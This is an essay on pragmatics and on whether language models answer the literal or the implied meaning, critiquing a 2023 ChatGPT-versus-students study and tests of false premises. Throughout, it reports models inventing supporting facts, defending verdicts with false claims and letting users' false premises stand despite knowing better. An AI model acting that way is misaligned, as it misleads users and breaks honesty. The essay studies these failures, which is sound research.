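# Do Language Models Answer the Literal Text or the Implied Meaning?

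## Literal meaning, implied meaning and what a reader must add

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people convey more than the literal meaning of their words. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) illustrate it in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* with a short exchange. One person asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other answers, "I wore gloves." Literally, the answer means only that the speaker wore gloves at some time in the past, but any competent listener takes it as a no. To do so, the listener must know, though neither person mentions it, that gloves prevent fingerprints by keeping bare skin off surfaces.

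Like a human reader, a language model that answers questions has to get from the words of a text to what it conveys. This takes several abilities that linguists and psychologists distinguish, and a reader can have one without the others. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Chinese high-school students the same reading tests and found that ChatGPT did better on some kinds of inference and the students on others.

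### Saying and implicating

The literal meaning of a sentence is the meaning its words and grammar give it, apart from what the speaker wants to convey. Even the most literal reader needs some context to settle references and choose between senses. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), which gave the subject most of its vocabulary, uses the example "He is in the grip of a vice". Someone who knows English but not the circumstances can tell that some male creature either has a bad habit he cannot shake off or has caught part of his body in a tool. To know fully what the speaker said, the listener must also find out who "he" is, when the sentence was spoken, and which kind of vice is meant.

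An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer infers from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. Grice called that assumption the cooperative principle. People in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He divided the principle into four groups of maxims, called Quantity, Quality, Relation and Manner. Under Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, a speaker should not say what they believe is false or have no evidence for. Under Relation, a speaker should be relevant, and under Manner, clear, brief and orderly.

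In Grice's example, a driver standing by a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so he implies that it might be. Maxims can also conflict. If someone asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France", the answer is less informative than the question calls for. The speaker probably could not be more exact without guessing, so the hearer infers that the speaker does not know which town it is.

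Grice held that a hearer must in principle be able to work out an implicature by argument, however quickly he grasps it in practice. In the gloves example, the speaker has said that he wore gloves, and nothing suggests that he has stopped cooperating, so his remark should bear on the question about fingerprints. It does so only if he means that the gloves prevented them. He can expect his hearer to see this and has done nothing to block the conclusion, so he means no. If the question were "Did you dress for the cold?", the same answer would mean yes.

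The difference between saying and implicating matters outside linguistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, a speaker who says something she believes false is lying, while one who says something true to implicate something false is only misleading. For example, a burglar who took his gloves off to open the safe is misleading, not lying, if he says only that he wore gloves.

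A literal error is a wrong answer that fits the literal meaning of a question when the questioner meant the implied one. Ruis and colleagues got a mild example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked "Have you seen my phone?", it replied that it had. A person would more likely have said where the phone was.

### What a sentence takes for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "She stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. The usual way to detect a presupposition is to negate the sentence and check what it still takes for granted. "She did not stop smoking" no longer means that she quit, but it still takes for granted that she used to smoke. So do "Did she stop smoking?" and "If she stopped smoking, she will feel better." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) recommends trying several of these sentence forms,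 because negation alone can mislead. For example, "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't.

Implicature and presupposition are easy to confuse, since the speaker states neither outright. What separates them is whether the speaker can take the thing back without contradiction. Suppose someone asks whether Anna would like a cigarette and hears "She stopped smoking". That one sentence carries three kinds of content:

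| What the hearer learns | Kind | Survives "She did not stop smoking"? | Can the speaker cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna does not smoke now | Entailment (follows from what the sentence says) | No | No |
| Anna used to smoke | Presupposition | Yes | No |
| Anna would not like a cigarette | Implicature | No | Yes: "She stopped smoking, but she'd love one tonight" |

"She stopped smoking, but she never smoked" is a contradiction, or at best a retraction. But the cancelling test works only for plain statements. Under negation, a speaker can cancel the presupposition, as in "She didn't stop smoking; she never smoked." A speaker can also cancel it when answering a question. "Did she stop smoking?" "No, she never did smoke" is an ordinary exchange. This matters for chat models because users mostly ask them questions. A false premise is a presupposition or stated assumption in a question that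 is untrue or makes no sense. Pushback is a reply that points out the false premise instead of simply answering the question as asked, and the grammar of a question allows it.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how a false presupposition affects the truth of a sentence. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false, since France has no king. P. F. Strawson replied that it is neither true nor false. If a test asks whether the King of France is bald and allows only "yes" or "no", "no" is correct on Russell's view, but neither answer is correct on Strawson's. On both views, a questioner who is told only "no" could still believe that France has a king who isn't bald.

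Listeners accept most presuppositions without comment, as if the parties had already agreed on them. This is called accommodation. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) stated the rule that if someone says something that requires a presupposition nobody has yet made, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within limits and provided that nobody objects. This is why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds odd. Listeners have already accepted from the first half that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing. The sentence sounds fine if the two halves are reversed.

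According to Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), accommodation changes the common ground, which is the background information that the parties share and recognise that they share. Suppose Alice excuses herself from a meeting by saying, "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob may never have heard of a sister, but he adds her to what they both take for granted without asking for proof. Stalnaker also allows that people may assume something for the moment, or even keep up a pretence that both see through, so common ground can differ from belief and a hearer can accommodate something he does not believe.

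Conversation could hardly proceed without accommodation, which is a fault only when the hearer has good reason to think the presupposition false. How far hearers will accommodate a presupposition depends on how plausible it is. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, point out that a hearer who knows nothing about a speaker's pets will more readily accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than "I have to take my penguin to the vet."

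### What the text leaves out

Some conclusions depend more on knowledge of the world than on the speaker's intentions. A knowledge-based inference requires a fact that the text does not state. In *Inferential Processing in Autistic and Non-Autistic Readers*, Howard, Martin and colleagues (2026) give the example of Sally, who had forgotten her umbrella and whose hair was soaking wet when she reached the office. Readers infer that it rained, although the text does not mention rain. They contrast such inferences with text-connecting ones, which readers can make largely from the wording, such as working out who "he" refers to.

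The two kinds of notion overlap but can also occur separately. In the gloves exchange, the hearer can work out the implicature only by using knowledge about skin and surfaces. But the example of Sally and the rain doesn't require the reader to guess that a speaker means one thing by saying another, and a reader needs no particular knowledge of athletes to take "some athletes smoke" as suggesting that not all of them do.

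There is evidence that people can be stronger in some of these abilities than in others. Howard and colleagues review studies in which autistic adults understood presuppositions ("James stopped eating meat") and inferred "not all" from "some" as accurately as other adults did. Autistic readers differed more consistently on inferences that draw on world knowledge or another person's state of mind, often taking longer or answering fewer questions correctly. The pattern varies, partly with age and language skill, but it shows that a single score for "reading between the lines" can average together quite different abilities.

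### Four routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which linguist invented the light bulb, and the chatbot answers "Thomas Edison" without noting that Edison was not a linguist. Ruis and colleagues mention questions of this kind from earlier research. At least four failures could have produced the chatbot's answer.

The model may lack the fact that Edison was not a linguist. (Here, a model "has" a fact only in the sense that it gives the fact when asked directly.) Or it may have the fact but not use it, because "invented the light bulb" was enough to produce the name. It may also detect the mistake and answer without correcting it, as people do when a correction seems rude or beside the point. Finally, it may infer something the text does not support, for instance that the user typed "linguist" by accident and wanted an inventor.

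That last step is an example of repair, which means reading an odd sentence as the more plausible one it resembles. People often repair each other's sentences, and it usually helps. But when the odd wording was deliberate, repair becomes over-reading, or inferring more than the text or speaker supports. For example, a teacher who wants to see whether pupils notice the word "linguist" does not want them to repair the question.

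Real replies are no easier to interpret. Sieker and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, in German, whether the AfD had resented that its politician Tino Chrupalla held a language course at the conference of a rival party, the CDU. They had made up the course. The model answered that the AfD had taken it badly, and added that some members had criticised it as cooperation with a party they reject. Sieker and colleagues sort replies into those that reject the false presupposition, those that accommodate it and those too imprecise to tell. This reply plainly accommodates it, but we can't tell from that label whether the model had no grounds for doubt, had grounds and did not use them, or played along. Nothing in the question supports the added claim that members criticised the course.

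Further questions can rule out some explanations. Asking what Edison did for a living shows whether the model lacks the fact. Asking whether anything is wrong with the question shows whether the model can find the mistake when prompted, but this is weaker evidence because the hint may be what makes it notice. To catch over-reading, a tester needs control sentences that look just as odd or suggestive but mean exactly what they say. A model that also "corrects" these has learned to react to how a sentence looks rather than to read it carefully.

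Psychologists face a similar problem with human readers. Howard and colleagues favour a theory called RI-Val, which divides comprehension into resonance (the text activates related memories), integration (the reader combines these with the text) and validation (the reader checks the result against prior knowledge). In one study they describe, autistic readers, like other readers, slowed down at a passage that clashed with a character's implied emotion, but they answered direct questions about that emotion less accurately. Their slowing suggests that they registered the clash even when their answers did not reflect it. Whether language models have anything like these stages is an open question, but the study gives a reason not to treat a wrong answer as proof that a model missed the implied meaning.

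### Building and testing a chat model

To build a chat model, developers first train a neural network on a very large body of writing to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses so that it answers. Ruis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instruction tuning. In one, annotators write a single instruction for a whole dataset. In the other, they write a new instruction for every example, which makes the training data more varied. Since late 2024, many developers have added reasoning training, which rewards the model for working its way to correct answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps can include an observation that the question is odd.

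Testers examine these models in three main formats. In multiple choice, the model picks from a list of answers. In a free answer, it writes what it likes and someone has to judge the result. Log-probability scoring asks for no written answer at all: the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to candidate answers. For the gloves, the tester would write the exchange out twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes", and count the model right if

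P(exchange + "which means no") > P(exchange + "which means yes").

Comparing the log-probabilities of candidate answers suits base models, which may not follow an instruction to answer. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning in more than a hundred languages, scores base models this way and has instruction-tuned models write their answers. When the candidates differ in length, it divides each log-probability by the answer's length in bytes. Without a correction like this, longer answers would tend to lose because each additional token lowers the answer's total probability.

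Each test format makes some mistakes more likely and hides others. In multiple choice, the implied reading is one of the options, so the model only has to recognise it. The model also cannot object to the question unless the designer adds an option such as "the question is mistaken". Free answers allow objections but are harder to score. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which compares the three formats, lists exact matching against a reference answer as one way to grade free text, but this would mark "Probably not" wrong if the reference answer were "no". Log-probability scoring is more lenient, as Ruis and colleagues acknowledge. If the right answer is "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 3 per cent, "yes" 2 per cent and some other word 40 per cent, it passes, although it would probably have said neither "yes" nor "no" if it had written its own answer.

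Results can depend heavily on the test format. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested one kind of implicature in several formats. The 6,000 items had the form "The movie is good", and the models were tested on whether they preferred "The movie is not excellent" or "The movie is excellent" as the conclusion. Cho compared the probabilities of the two sentences and also asked the models in words. The two methods agreed only weakly, with correlations of roughly 0.10 to 0.25. Qwen2 models scored very low on the probability comparison but in several cases almost perfectly when choosing between two numbered sentences. Nearly all the models did better when choosing between two sentences than when judging one at a time.

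The models were small, at most 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2 family, and old by 2026 standards, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. It is also unclear which format gave the more accurate result. The implied reading always contains an extra "not", which tends to lower its probability for reasons unrelated to implicature. In the numbered prompts that Cho prints, the implied reading comes first, so a model that habitually answered "1" would also score high.

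Comparisons between models can have the same problem. Ruis and colleagues had no access to the probabilities of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so they scored the text these two models wrote and reported those scores alongside log-probability scores for the other models.

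## The 2023 study that said chatbots presuppose a text is correct

In November 2023 Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of ChatGPT with Chinese senior-school students on three tests of inference from English texts. They concluded that the students worked out what the texts implied, while the chatbots relied on the literal meaning. They wrote that "the two ChatGPTs would presuppose the correctness of the sentence" unless it had a grammatical error or an obvious mistake, such as "the sun is square". They use "presuppose" to mean assuming that whatever a sentence says is true, which is not its meaning in linguistics.

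The 114 students were about 17 and came from one middle-ranking school. They had studied English for at least six years and were at a low-intermediate level. The chatbots were ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and the paid ChatGPT Plus, which ran on GPT-4. After discarding incomplete questionnaires, the researchers had 87 for the test of common sense and 82 each for the tests of emotion and cause. They had each chatbot fill in the same number of questionnaires.

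### Dead scientists and sweet congee

The common-sense test began with 13 statements about famous Chinese people and the customs of Fuzhou, a city in south-east China. Readers marked each one true or false and gave a brief reason. They then answered 15 multiple-choice questions about daily life, which the researchers took from practice papers for the gaokao, China's university entrance exam.

| | Local culture (13 items) | Daily life (15 items) |
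|---|---|---|
| Students | 86.83% | 67.66% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 61.98% | 75.17% |
| ChatGPT Plus (GPT-4) | 66.58% | 93.33% |

The students did better than both chatbots on statements about local culture and worse than both on statements about daily life. The claim that chatbots presume a text is correct comes from the local-culture statements.

According to one of these, the Xinhua News Agency had reported that Yuan Longping would give a speech at the students' school on 13 June 2023. Yuan, a rice scientist, had died in 2021. In three of its 87 runs, GPT-3.5 explained that the news was true because Xinhua had reported it. Another statement was that the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who died in 2009, had recorded a programme in 2023. A third concerned Liu Shaoqi, a head of state who died in 1969, and a high-speed train to Changsha. GPT-3.5 once replied that Liu had died in Beijing in 2012,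 but not because he took the train. Zhou and colleagues cite the Xinhua and Liu replies as examples of literal reading. But trusting a news agency is different from reading literally, and no reading of the Liu statement implies that he died in 2012. GPT-4 gave no wrong reasons for the first four statements, each of which a reader could reject because the person was dead.

GPT-4 did much worse on Fuzhou. One statement was that all families there get out dice and bowls on the night of the Mid-Autumn Festival to gamble for mooncakes, but this is a custom of Xiamen, another city in the province. Apparently in reply to this statement, GPT-4 wrote in all 87 runs that gambling for mooncakes was a unique traditional custom of Fuzhou.

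One pair of statements was about Aojiu congee, a festival porridge. The first was that the congee is sweet and salty, and the second was that it is sweet, which is correct. GPT-4 replied that it is both sweet and salty in 65 runs for the first statement and 62 for the second. GPT-3.5 did so in 41 and 13. The researchers infer that the chatbots accepted the first statement and used it to judge the second. That may be true, at least for GPT-4, but GPT-4 may instead have been wrong about the congee from the start. Giving it only the second statement in a new conversation would have separated the two explanations.

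The researchers also call the two statements contradictory, but they are literally compatible, because congee that is sweet and salty is sweet. They conflict only if the reader takes "sweet" to imply "and not salty", which is an implicature. If GPT-4 wrote "both sweet and salty" to correct the second statement, it went beyond literal meaning and rejected a sentence with no obvious mistake.

The daily-life questions partly tested vocabulary. One asked for the missing word in "Salina Joe began to ____ when she was one year old", with "sing", "cry", "say" and "talk" as the options. The printed answer is "say", though the correct word is "talk". GPT-4 averaged one error on this part, so the one answer marked wrong may have been correct.

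### Emotions that readers had to infer

For the emotion test, Zhou and colleagues adapted 24 short stories that psychologists published in 1992, each written to suggest one emotion. In one, a snowstorm has kept Jackie in her small house for two days. She reads two paragraphs of a book, flips through the television channels and keeps opening the refrigerator. Readers completed the sentence "At that moment, Jackie felt ____" with one word.

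The researchers compared the main answers with the expected word and its synonyms in an online thesaurus. By this standard, the students and GPT-4 each missed four emotions, and GPT-3.5 missed six. Some of the missed answers still seem like good readings. The students missed gratitude because most of them wrote words like "moved" and "warm", and GPT-4 missed happiness because it answered "proud" and "elated". For anger, both chatbots answered "betrayed" in all 82 runs. The researchers call this an overstatement, but a reader who exaggerates a character's feelings has still inferred them. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that the chatbots read only literally, and the researchers rate GPT-4 at least as highly as the students.

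The 2023 study also reports that the students used about 25 different words per story and the chatbots about 7, and interprets this as a sign that people sense finer differences in emotion. But it compared 82 people with one model run 82 times. Repeated runs show how much a single model's answers vary, which is why *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends them, but they can't show how a varied group of readers would answer.

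*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports the same problem when GPT-3.5 was given psychology studies designed for people. The model could give the same answer every time, which made it impossible to calculate the size of an effect. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) attributes this partly to sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. GPT-4's score of 93.33 per cent on the daily-life questions is 14 out of 15, which is what 87 answer sheets with the same single mistake would produce.

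### One horror story

The causal test used a single story, available in full in the University of Victoria's online reading exercise *The Death Car*. George and Marie are driving through the country at night when the radio warns of an escaped murderer. Their car breaks down under a large tree. George goes for help and tells Marie to hide in the car and open the door only if she hears three knocks. She hears scratching on the roof, then three slow knocks, then more knocks that go on all night. In the morning, policemen lead her away and tell her not to look back. She looks back and sees George hanging from the tree, his feet bumping on the car roof.

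Zhou and colleagues cut the ending, added that the murderer had hanged his earlier victims, and asked five questions. Asked what caused the bumping noise, 81.7 per cent of the students chose "George's legs" from four options. GPT-3.5 chose it in 2.44 per cent of its runs and GPT-4 in none. Asked why the police told Marie not to look back, 96.34 per cent of the students chose the option that she might see George's body hanging under the tree. GPT-3.5 chose it in 29.27 per cent of its runs and GPT-4 in all of them. So GPT-4 inferred that George was hanging there but did not use this to explain the bumps.

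The other three questions were open-ended. All 82 students said that George had died, while GPT-3.5 more often said he had met the murderer, been attacked or got lost. Most students said George's body was making the scratching sound. GPT-4 usually wrote that the murderer was trying to get into the car, and GPT-3.5 named the murderer or the branches. The chatbots' answers weren't literal readings either, because the story doesn't mention branches on the roof or anyone trying to get in. The chatbots made different inferences than the students did, and the original ending doesn't show who was right about the scratching, because it explains only the bumping.

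The researchers then gave both chatbots a four-step prompt to set out the plot from opening to follow-up, list the details that might affect the ending, decide which characters the story was about, and revise their answers. GPT-4 now attributed the bumping to George's legs and suggested that his body might have caused the scratching. GPT-3.5 still attributed both to the branches. The researchers call it a "stupid" reader, good at reasoning with literal text but unable to draw deeper inferences from the whole story.

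GPT-4's answer changed even though the model and the story stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed habit of literal reading. It could combine the clues but had not done so at first. The cause of the change is less clear, because an instruction to revise may itself suggest that an answer is wrong, and the researchers did not compare their prompt with a simple request to think again. They quote the revised answers but give no counts.

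One story is also a small basis for a conclusion about causal inference, and later tests of passage reading use many texts. The University of Victoria attributes the story to a common urban legend, so it could have been in either model's training data, along with its ending. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists such contamination among the threats to psychological tests of language models, because a model may recognise an item without doing the reasoning the item is meant to measure. GPT-4's complete failure on the bumping noise suggests that it was not simply reciting the ending, but its perfect score on the last question is harder to interpret.

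### Did the chatbots assume that the statements were true?

A chatbot that presumed every grammatical and non-absurd statement correct would have marked nearly all of the 13 local-culture statements true. Judging by the printed answers and the replies that Zhou and colleagues treat as right or wrong, at least ten were false, so such a chatbot would have scored at most 3 out of 13, or 23 per cent. GPT-3.5 scored 62 per cent and GPT-4 67 per cent. With at most three true statements on the list, even GPT-3.5 must have rejected at least five false ones in an average run.

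At least one of the mistakes the chatbots rejected was not obvious. The sentence about a speech by Yuan Longping looks normal to anyone who does not know that he is dead. A defender of the claim could define an "obvious" mistake as one that the chatbot notices, but then the claim would be true by definition and no test could count against it. The study also reports no item as absurd as the square sun, so its data do not show how the chatbots would have treated one.

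GPT-4's errors were concentrated in a few statements. It averaged 4.34 errors per run on local culture, about 378 in total. It defended the supposed Fuzhou custom 87 times, the salty congee 65 times and another false statement 74 times. If it marked the statement true each time, these three account for 226 errors, about 60 per cent. If its answers to the first four statements were as good as its reasons, it scored about 52 per cent on the other nine, roughly the same as guessing.

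The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 lacked the facts about Fuzhou. The researchers suggest this too, arguing that local cultures are outside ChatGPT's training data. They chose students from nearby cities, who should have heard of the customs or taken part in them. Students from the other end of China would have been a useful comparison, since they might have read the sentences just as well and still failed.

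When GPT-4 had the facts, it used them. It rejected the speech even though the great majority of its training data ended in September 2021, only a few months after Yuan's death (OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

The chatbots invented supporting facts, and ignorance doesn't explain why. In 69 runs, GPT-3.5 backed a false statement by asserting that the writer Lu Xun had taught at Fuzhou University. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward models for guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams reward students. A true/false test also rewards guessing, since it gives no marks for "I don't know". The students guessed too, but wrote that they had never heard of the custom or had no idea. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered that it lacked the information to judge, which a reader who presumed the text correct would have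 had no reason to say.

The order of the task may also have mattered, because the instructions asked for a verdict before a reason. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answering yes-or-no questions in this order. For example, when asked whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator who went to the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale. In a separate conversation, it said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin. Both models gave "yes" or "no" as their first token more than 95 per cent of the time, then defended wrong answers with false claims. When the researchers presented those claims separately, GPT-3.5 recognised 67 per cent as false and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent.

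GPT-3.5's claim that Lu Xun had a post in Fuzhou could be a justification of this kind, produced because the model had already written "true". This could have been checked easily by asking it separately where Lu Xun taught. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues chose problems they expected to be too hard for a model to solve in a single step, whereas the Fuzhou statements mostly required recall.

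A few replies contradicted themselves. GPT-3.5 once marked the statement about Qian Xuesen true, gave a date for his death and added that the statement was therefore correct. GPT-4 once marked true a statement that lychee pork is named after lychees in the recipe, then explained that the name comes from the pork's appearance. In both cases the model produced the fact it needed only after giving its verdict, so the error was a failure to use that fact and not a result of missing knowledge or literal reading.

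### Why true-or-false answers say little about literal reading

The statement about Yuan's speech means the same thing whether or not the reader knows that he is dead. Readers' answers depend on whether they know that fact, not on how literally they read. A test of whether readers go by literal or implied meaning needs items on which the two lead to different answers. None of the examples that Zhou and colleagues print from the local-culture test is of this kind, except the congee pair, where the difference seems to be accidental.

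The examples also don't isolate presupposition in the linguist's sense. The statement about mooncakes asserts that families in Fuzhou gamble for them, and the reader's task is to judge that assertion. Someone who asked "Why do families in Fuzhou gamble for mooncakes?" would be taking the custom for granted, and the chatbot would have to object without being asked whether the custom exists. Tests of false premises use questions like this one. A chatbot could judge statements well but miss false premises in questions, or the reverse.

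Requiring a plain verdict can also hide what a model has understood. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* describes a 2024 experiment in which Strachan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could recognise a faux pas. GPT-4 failed when asked whether the speaker had known the relevant fact, because it did not commit to an answer unless it was nearly certain. It succeeded when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 sometimes called a statement partly right and partly wrong, although the instructions allowed only true or false. In one such reply, it accepted the description of how cooks make a local dish but denied that the dish contains swallow. That reply shows GPT-4 checking the parts of a statement separately, which would be surprising if it presumed the whole statement to be correct.

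Small changes in wording can also alter answers. Lin cites work in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to show. Running the same questionnaire 87 times can't reveal this sensitivity to wording. To detect it, the researchers would have had to word each statement in several ways.

### OpenAI's remark on gullibility

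Zhou and colleagues support their claim with a remark by OpenAI, which developed both models. OpenAI wrote in its section on GPT-4's limitations that the model could sometimes be "overly gullible in accepting obviously false statements from a user". The researchers add that the older GPT-3.5 must be worse.

The remark suggests that GPT-4 accepted some things it should have questioned. But it concerns obviously false statements, which the researchers exclude from their claim. If OpenAI was right, chatbots sometimes accept even an obvious falsehood like the square sun. The remark is also only one clause in a list of weaknesses and gives no rate, and "sometimes" doesn't establish a general rule about how the model reads.

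The same part of the report contains an example of a different mistake. A multiple-choice question described an American guitarist and rock singer named Elvis, the son of an actor, and asked for his surname. GPT-4 chose Presley, but Presley's father was not an actor, and the right answer was Perkins. The model gave the familiar answer and overlooked a detail that ruled it out, rather than trusting the text too much.

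Grouping "the two ChatGPTs" together is another problem, because their errors differed. GPT-3.5 produced the reply about Xinhua and the persistent branches, while GPT-4 was right about the dead scientists and changed its answer about the bumping noise. *Examples of Prompts that Make GPT-4 Output Falsehoods*, from July 2023, reports that very few of the prompts that fooled GPT-3.5 also fooled GPT-4. A claim about how chatbots read has to specify which chatbots, and by late 2026 both of these are several generations old.

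### The separate claims

The sentence about presuming a text correct contains several claims, and a model could fit one without fitting the others, so each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | What a test of it needs |
|---|---|
| Models accept false assumptions in questions | A question that takes the mistake for granted, and a separate check that the model has the correct fact |
| Models overlook errors in a text | Errors that the model can recognise in isolation, in a task that does not ask for them, with equally odd but correct sentences as controls |
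| Models miss what a speaker implies | Items on which the literal and the implied meaning lead to different answers |
| Models fail to use facts that everyone leaves unsaid | Facts so common that the model certainly has them, unlike the recipes of Fuzhou |
| Models fail to connect clues across a passage | Many passages, preferably ones that are not already online with their endings |
| Models give a familiar answer in place of the one that the words require | Wording that differs from a well-known question in a detail that changes the answer |

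## Questions built on false assumptions

Someone who asks "Where can I park near the museum's back entrance?" assumes that the museum has a back entrance, and a helpful listener names a car park without checking. Often the listener has no way to check, as when a user asks a chatbot to suggest a birthday present for their sister and the chatbot cannot find out whether the sister exists. Accepting such assumptions, called accommodation, saves time and usually does no harm because speakers tend to have the facts right.

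Answering a question without correcting its false assumption misleads the asker when the person answering knows better, or when the asker thinks they do. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who believes France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary answers "65", Peter will conclude that she believes in the king too. A chatbot that accepts a user's false assumption can reinforce it in the same way, perhaps more effectively, since people often consult chatbots because they expect them to know more. Sieker and colleagues cite experiments in which people found presupposed information more persuasive than information stated outright.

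Lachenmaier and colleagues argue that a model should not silently accept a presupposition it can't verify, and should say that it lacks the knowledge. This is too strong as a general rule, because the chatbot would have to question whether a user who mentions their sister has one. The rule is more reasonable for public facts such as a political party's policies, which they tested.

Researchers had already collected many questions with false premises. *CREPE* took them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and *(QA)²* took them from search-engine queries. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, cite a question from *(QA)²* about where in Southampton the Titanic was built, though it was built in Belfast. As with the linguist and the light bulb, a model that names a Southampton shipyard may lack the correct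 fact, or may have it and still answer as if the premise were true.

### Asking for the fact, then asking the loaded question

A tester can separate these two cases by asking about the fact directly and then asking a question that assumes the opposite. Lachenmaier and colleagues did this in German, using the positions of four German parties on 38 policy claims before the 2024 European election. They took the positions from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official website that helps voters compare parties. The far-right AfD, for example, favours permanent border controls between EU member states.

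For each position, the researchers asked whether the party held it and whether the party held the opposite. The correct answers were yes and no, respectively. They then asked loaded questions, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD was not in favour of border controls. They asked GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each question three times.

The researchers asked two direct questions about each position, one whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no, and gave the model three attempts at each. They credited it with a strong correct belief only if it got all six answers right. A model that agreed with everything would get three right without knowing anything, and they classed that score as no belief or a weak one.

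| | Direct questions, correct answer "yes" | Direct questions, correct answer "no" | Loaded questions: rejected the premise | Accommodated it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% |

Llama did little better than guessing on the direct questions, so its replies to the loaded ones reveal little about how it responds to false premises it has the knowledge to correct. GPT-4o's results are more informative. When it got at most one of the six direct answers right, it accommodated the false premise all three times in 85 per cent of cases, which a lack of knowledge is enough to explain. But when it got all six right, it rejected the premise all three times in only 53 per cent of cases. In the other 47 per cent, it failed at least once to correct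 a user who had the party's position backwards, even though it could reliably state that position when asked.

Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate human face-saving, the habit of avoiding contradiction so as not to embarrass people. They point out that GPT-4o and Mistral did much better on direct questions when the correct answer was yes. But a tendency to say yes, unrelated to face-saving, would produce the same gap. Or the models may never have checked the premise. Sieker and colleagues review evidence that people process presupposed information faster and less critically than asserted information, and something similar could happen in a model. The replies alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

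A more serious gap in the study is that the researchers collected replies to loaded questions with true premises but did not analyse them. GPT-4o was more likely to reject false premises about the AfD than about other parties, even when its answers to the direct questions were poor. It may have recognised more of these falsehoods than its answers to the direct questions suggest, or it may have been inclined to dispute anything a user said about the AfD. Its replies to true premises about the party would have helped to decide between these explanations.

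### Plausibility matters more than the trigger word

In their other experiment, the researchers asked the same three models about invented events, such as the language course at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 84 per cent of these false premises, Llama 16 per cent and Mistral 2 per cent. By comparison, GPT-4o rejected 38 per cent of the false premises about policy.

GPT-4o scored higher even though it could hardly have learnt that an invented event did not happen. It had to object that the event was unlikely. In one reply, it explained that a leading politician of the centre-left SPD would not normally give a speech at the conference of the centre-right CDU. So a model can push back without knowing the specific fact. The policy questions show that it can also fail to push back when it does know the fact.

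Sieker and colleagues tested what affected the replies by combining 23 trigger expressions (words that introduce a presupposition, such as "resent" or "stopped") with three kinds of sentence, likely and unlikely activities, and eight pairings of parties. This gave 1,104 prompts.

Plausibility had the clearest effect. GPT-4o accommodated 18 per cent of the premises about likely activities, such as giving a speech, and 2 per cent of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. It also rejected fewer premises when the parties were politically close (70 per cent for the SPD and the left-wing Die Linke) than when they were far apart (91 per cent for Die Linke and the AfD). Plausibility affects people too, but the researchers had no human replies to the same questions.

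Wording mattered less, at least for GPT-4o. It accepted 14 per cent of false premises introduced by verbs like "regret" and "resent", and 4 per cent of those introduced by quantifiers. But after the researchers accounted for other factors, the type of word introducing a premise had no clear effect on whether GPT-4o or Llama accepted or rejected it. Adding a negation or a word like "possibly" to the question made almost no difference to GPT-4o's responses. Llama's varied more, with 21 per cent of false premises rejected in plain questions and 9 per cent in questions with "possibly".

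A model can also identify presuppositions correctly for the wrong reason. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences like "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife." Most people take this to mean that Theo has a wife. Some formal theories of presupposition predict only that he has a wife *if he hates sonnets*, because the second half only has to make sense if the first half is true. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem.

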